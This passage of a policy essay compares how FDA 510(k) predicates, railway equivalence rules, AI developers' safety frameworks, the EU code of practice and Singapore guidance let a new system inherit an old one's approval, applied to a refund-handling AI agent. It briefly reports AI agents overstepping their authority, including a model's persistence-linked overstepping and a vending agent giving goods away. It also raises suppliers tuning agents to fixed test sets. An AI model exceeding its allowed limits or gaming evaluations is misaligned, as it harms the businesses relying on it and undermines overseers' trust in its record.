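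Under FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the maker of a new device must show that it has the same intended use as one already on sale. If the two devices have different technological characteristics, the maker must also show that the differences do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one.

The condition about different questions would matter most for an AI agent. If B had a newer language model than A, the shop would still mainly ask how often the agent pays the wrong amount. But if B also kept notes on customers and A didn't, the shop would have to ask whether a false note could make later refunds wrong, and A's record would contain no evidence about that. Credits would probably fail the earlier condition, since the FDA treats a changed use as a new one when the change may affect safety and a comparison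 with the predicate can't settle the matter.

New devices are rarely identical to their predicates, so most of the FDA's review work concerns the differences. A maker can usually establish the similarities by describing materials, specifications and technology, but the greater the differences that could affect safety, the more evidence it needs. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to decide. Congress had wanted a middle course from the start. A 1976 House report, quoted in FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, warned against both limiting equivalence to identical devices and extending it to everything sold for the same purpose.

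If the FDA refuses a device because the maker supplied too little data, the maker can apply again with more. If it refuses because the device has no suitable predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, the device goes into Class III, and the maker normally has to prove its safety independently. The FDA then gives the old product's record zero weight, in the sense used for B's error rate.

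### Chains of predecessors

Once the FDA has cleared a device, makers can use it as the predicate for another, which can itself become a predicate once cleared. Some of these chains go back to devices sold before the 1976 law took effect, which qualify as predicates even though they never went through this review.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces such chains for the meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, and reports that one mesh from before 1976, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Two of them predated the law, and six had no public summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without details and included no clinical data. The makers may have given the FDA more evidence than it published, but an outsider can't check what the later clearances were based on.

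In a chain like this, a new system inherits approval but no track record. The shop would create such a chain if it let A work unchecked because A resembled an earlier program whose errors nobody had counted, and then let B work unchecked because B resembled A.

Small differences can also add up over successive replacements. Suppose the shop accepts any new agent whose error rate is no more than 20% above its predecessor's, because the shop's tests can't detect a smaller difference. Ten replacements could then raise the error rate from 0.5% to 3.1% without any of them failing the comparison. The shop could prevent this by comparing every new agent with the first one as well as with its predecessor.

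A maker may also cite several predicates, for example to combine features of two devices in one. Everhart and colleagues found that devices with multiple predicates were more likely to be recalled, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). This makes sense because the combination may have no record even if each part has a good one. The same applies to an agent that combines A's tools with another company's model.

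### Recalls among the descendants

The FDA can't clear a device based on a predicate that the agency has taken off the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But makers usually carry out recalls voluntarily, as FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains, so a recalled device can still serve as a predicate.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, for defects with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

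That percentage is hard to interpret alone because every device in the sample had been recalled. The researchers therefore also started from predicates and examined the devices cleared on the basis of them. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This doesn't show that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device are harder to make safely, and matching may not have removed all such differences. But the cause matters less to somebody deciding which new devices to watch. A predecessor's recall is a strong warning about its successor, whether the two share a faulty part or are only the same kind of hard-to-make device.

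Class I recalls are rare, however. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found them for 11 of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), or 0.3%. If a recalled predicate multiplied that risk by 6.4, about 98% of the successors would still have no Class I recall. A regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence about these successors without banning them all.

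Everhart and colleagues found a smaller increase. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The two results are compatible because Kadakia and colleagues counted only the most serious recalls and compared devices with matched controls instead of the average.

Everhart and colleagues also found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates. Perhaps a device that makers still copy after many years has worked well. The FDA had considered steering makers away from predicates more than ten years old, but public comments persuaded it that age was a poor criterion. An old implant may have long-term evidence of safety that a new one lacks, while recently cleared software may have better protection against attack. Both points apply to AI agents, and the newest agent available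 is usually the one a shop knows least about, which is a drawback of always comparing B with it.

In its 2023 draft, the FDA instead advised makers to prefer predicates that had gone through well-established tests, had performed as expected in use, and had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. It advised makers with no better choice to explain how the new device deals with the predicate's known faults. The advice is sensible but not binding, and a later FDA list of planned guidance still includes it as unfinished. Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole for recalled predicates would take an act of Congress.

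### The case for the route

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Critics often point to the share of recalled devices that came through 510(k), which was 97% in the same study. But if about 98% of reviewed devices take this route, 97% of recalls is roughly what one would expect from two equally safe routes.

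These figures don't show that comparison with a predicate is a better test than independent proof, because the devices that need full approval are more dangerous to begin with. A fault in a heart valve is more likely to lead to a serious recall than a fault in a bandage. The sorting of devices by risk is also imperfect. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* summarises a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. The FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices through 510(k), and 13 of those 80 belonged to Class III, which should normally have had the stricter review.

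Independent evidence gathered before sale also seems to predict recalls poorly. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with full approval and found that most features of the devices and their trials had no significant association with recall, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Moderate effects could easily go undetected in a sample of 193. Still, the researchers concluded that regulators need to monitor devices closely after release, and the same would hold for an agent that had passed every test the shop could devise.

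The main argument for the route is that most new devices are modest changes to old ones. If every change required a full trial, many improvements would never be worth making, and patients would keep the older device with its known faults. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked with Everhart on the recall study, defends the route because it encourages innovation and competition, but asks for more guidance for submissions whose characteristics suggest a higher risk.

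I think the defence justifies letting a new device inherit approval, but not the choice of which earlier devices it can inherit from. The FDA saves a great deal of work by not re-examining what it already knows about a device, but it gains nothing comparable by letting a maker rely on a device whose design has already failed.

### Changes approved in advance

Software that uses AI to read scans may change several times a year, and a new submission for each update would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks.

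For example, a company might sell a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the program on images from new scanners and release the new version without seeking approval again, provided that the new version still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The company would need a new review if it wanted the program to look for tumours too.

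The FDA judges the kind of change before the successor exists, and the maker then decides whether each successor fits it. If another company uses such a device as a predicate, the law requires it to compare its new product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under the plan. This stops small unreviewed changes from becoming the baseline for the next device.

The refund shop could write a similar plan for B's updates. An update could run under B's current level of oversight if it made no more than a set number of errors on A's 2,000 old requests and kept the same tools and payment limits. The plan would not cover permission to issue larger credits. If the supplier sees the same 2,000 requests before every update, it may tune the agent to them, so the shop should keep some cases private and add new ones.

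### Overall equivalence on the railway

French railway law has a simpler rule, known in English as "globally at least equivalent". As Littlewood and colleagues describe it, a system must be at least as safe after a change as it was before.

"Globally" refers to safety overall. A new signalling system may carry more risk than the old one in some situations if it reduces the risk by at least as much in others. On the refund desk, B could make more errors on discounted bundles than A did, as long as it lost no more money in total. The rule would therefore accept a successor that makes errors where the staff don't expect them. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that such errors can worsen the joint result of the staff and the agent. To apply the rule properly, the shop would have to compare the joint result of A and its reviewers with that of B and its reviewers.

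The standard also depends on how good the earlier system was. A railway with an excellent record has to match it, but one with a poor record can satisfy the rule without improving. For the shop, requiring B to be no worse than A makes sense only if A was good enough.

Littlewood and colleagues treat this rule and the FDA's as informal ways of expressing the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one. A ruling that two systems are equivalent doesn't show how confident anyone is in that belief.

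### New versions of general AI models

Under the rules for devices and railways, the test is whether the new system is at least as safe as the old one. AI developers' safety frameworks, which deal with severe harms such as help in building weapons, are mostly based on whether a new model is more capable. A more capable model may be better both at its job and at causing these harms, so greater capability is a reason to assess it again.

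Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied in mid-2025, required a full assessment for any model notably more capable than the last one assessed. Anthropic drew the line at a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in method, or at six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

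Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, fell below both thresholds. Anthropic published an addendum to the system card for the earlier model, Claude Opus 4, instead of a complete new safety report. It ran part of the assessment voluntarily and kept the same level of safeguards. The earlier model's assessment thus carried over, with a few new tests to check that nothing important had changed. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

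OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a fresh safeguards assessment for a new or updated model that might reach a level of capability whose risks no earlier safeguards report covers. An unchanged model can also need one if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by publishing its weights. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.

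A trigger based on capability can miss a change in behaviour, such as the greater persistence that OpenAI linked to GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping. A developer could make such a change with little extra computing and hardly any effect on benchmark scores. A shop that cares whether B stays within its authority should therefore treat a change in what training rewards as a reason to test again, even when the supplier calls the update minor.

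The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rule on inheritance. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk, meaning a severe risk on a large scale. The reference model must have completed the code's full risk process or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The new model must meet three conditions:

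- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, permissions or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions can, among other things, skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects. The second condition rules out most flagship successors, since developers generally release a new flagship because it can do more than the last one. Smaller or cheaper versions are more likely to meet it. Like 510(k), the code accepts some old products as a starting point because they were already on sale.

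Under the code, if the reference model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or put the newer model through the full process. By contrast, the American bar on withdrawn predicates applies when the FDA decides on a new device and doesn't by itself undo clearances already given.

The code supplements the EU's AI Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the Act suits agents because, they argue, it tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version with improved models and better oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*. Its good record with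 one group of customers was a poor guide to how it would do with another.

### Autonomy that an agent has earned

Most of these rules compare a new product with an old one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, deals more directly with an agent's record at work. In its companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that people may relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that it earns its autonomy instead of receiving it by default. They advise developers to use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax the requirements, and organisations that deploy agents to match their checks to the risk, complexity and reversibility of each action.

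The principle on human oversight doesn't specify whether a new agent inherits the autonomy an earlier one earned. The shop could treat autonomy as belonging to the agent that earned it and review every refund B handles at first, or treat it as belonging to the job and give B all of A's permissions on its first morning. The wording favours the first reading, since it refers to agents demonstrating reliability, but it doesn't define what counts as the same agent. A shop that changes only the model behind B could therefore claim that B had already earned its permissions.

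Two other principles in the companion report help a little. The first is that agents need clear criteria for release, updates and withdrawal, and continuing reassessment after release. The second is that monitoring should check whether an agent is still in its approved state, without relying on the agent's own reports, because changes in its memory and surroundings may change how it behaves. By that standard, replacing an agent ought to prompt a new decision, because it changes far more than a few weeks of accumulated memory does.

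Bengio and colleagues list the retirement of agents among the subjects for future work, including revoking the old agent's credentials and preserving audit evidence. If B takes over A's login, it inherits A's permissions even if nobody intended it to. If the shop deletes A's logs, it loses the cases it needs for testing B.

### Who judges, on what evidence, and until when

The table compares the rules on three points.

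| Rule | Who judges similarity | Evidence needed | What ends the inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The FDA, against a predicate the maker proposes | Same intended use, and data on differences that could affect safety | A new use or different questions; a voluntary recall of the predicate doesn't |
| Change control plan | The FDA for the plan, the maker for each update | Tests fixed in advance | A failed test or a change outside the plan |
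| French railway rule | The authorities, on the applicant's case | Overall safety at least equal to that before the change | A drop in overall safety |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Training scale, capability tests, conditions of use | A large enough gain in capability or, for OpenAI, a change in use that existing safeguards don't cover |
| EU code | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Quick tests, and no known difference that raises the risk | Higher capability, a new way to cause harm, or a reference model that loses its status |
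| Singapore guidance | Developers and organisations that deploy agents | The agent's own performance | Left open for a replaced agent |

Several of these rules let the party that gains from a finding of similarity make that finding. An AI developer can release an update sooner if it calls the update minor. The maker of a medical device has the same incentive when it picks a predicate, but the FDA can reject the comparison. The shop has no regulator to check the comparison, so it should be wary of treating a supplier's description of B as evidence that A's record applies. The shop's own replay of A's old requests is better evidence, and the supplier can't easily influence it.

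These rules require a yes-or-no judgment about whether two systems are alike enough. Unlike the weight *w*, they don't convert a predecessor's counted errors into a number of successes for its successor. This makes them easier to enforce, but it discards information. A predicate with 20 years of safe use and one with a single year can qualify equally well, although the first should give a regulator much more confidence in the next device.

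The rules differ most in whether a problem discovered in an old system triggers a review of the systems that inherited its approval. Only the EU code sets a deadline for that review. The shop can follow that example with little effort. Whenever it relaxes its checks on B because of A's record, it can note which part of the record it relied on. If a recheck finds that A made 25 errors instead of 10, or that it once exceeded its limits without anyone noticing, the staff will know which of B's permissions to review.
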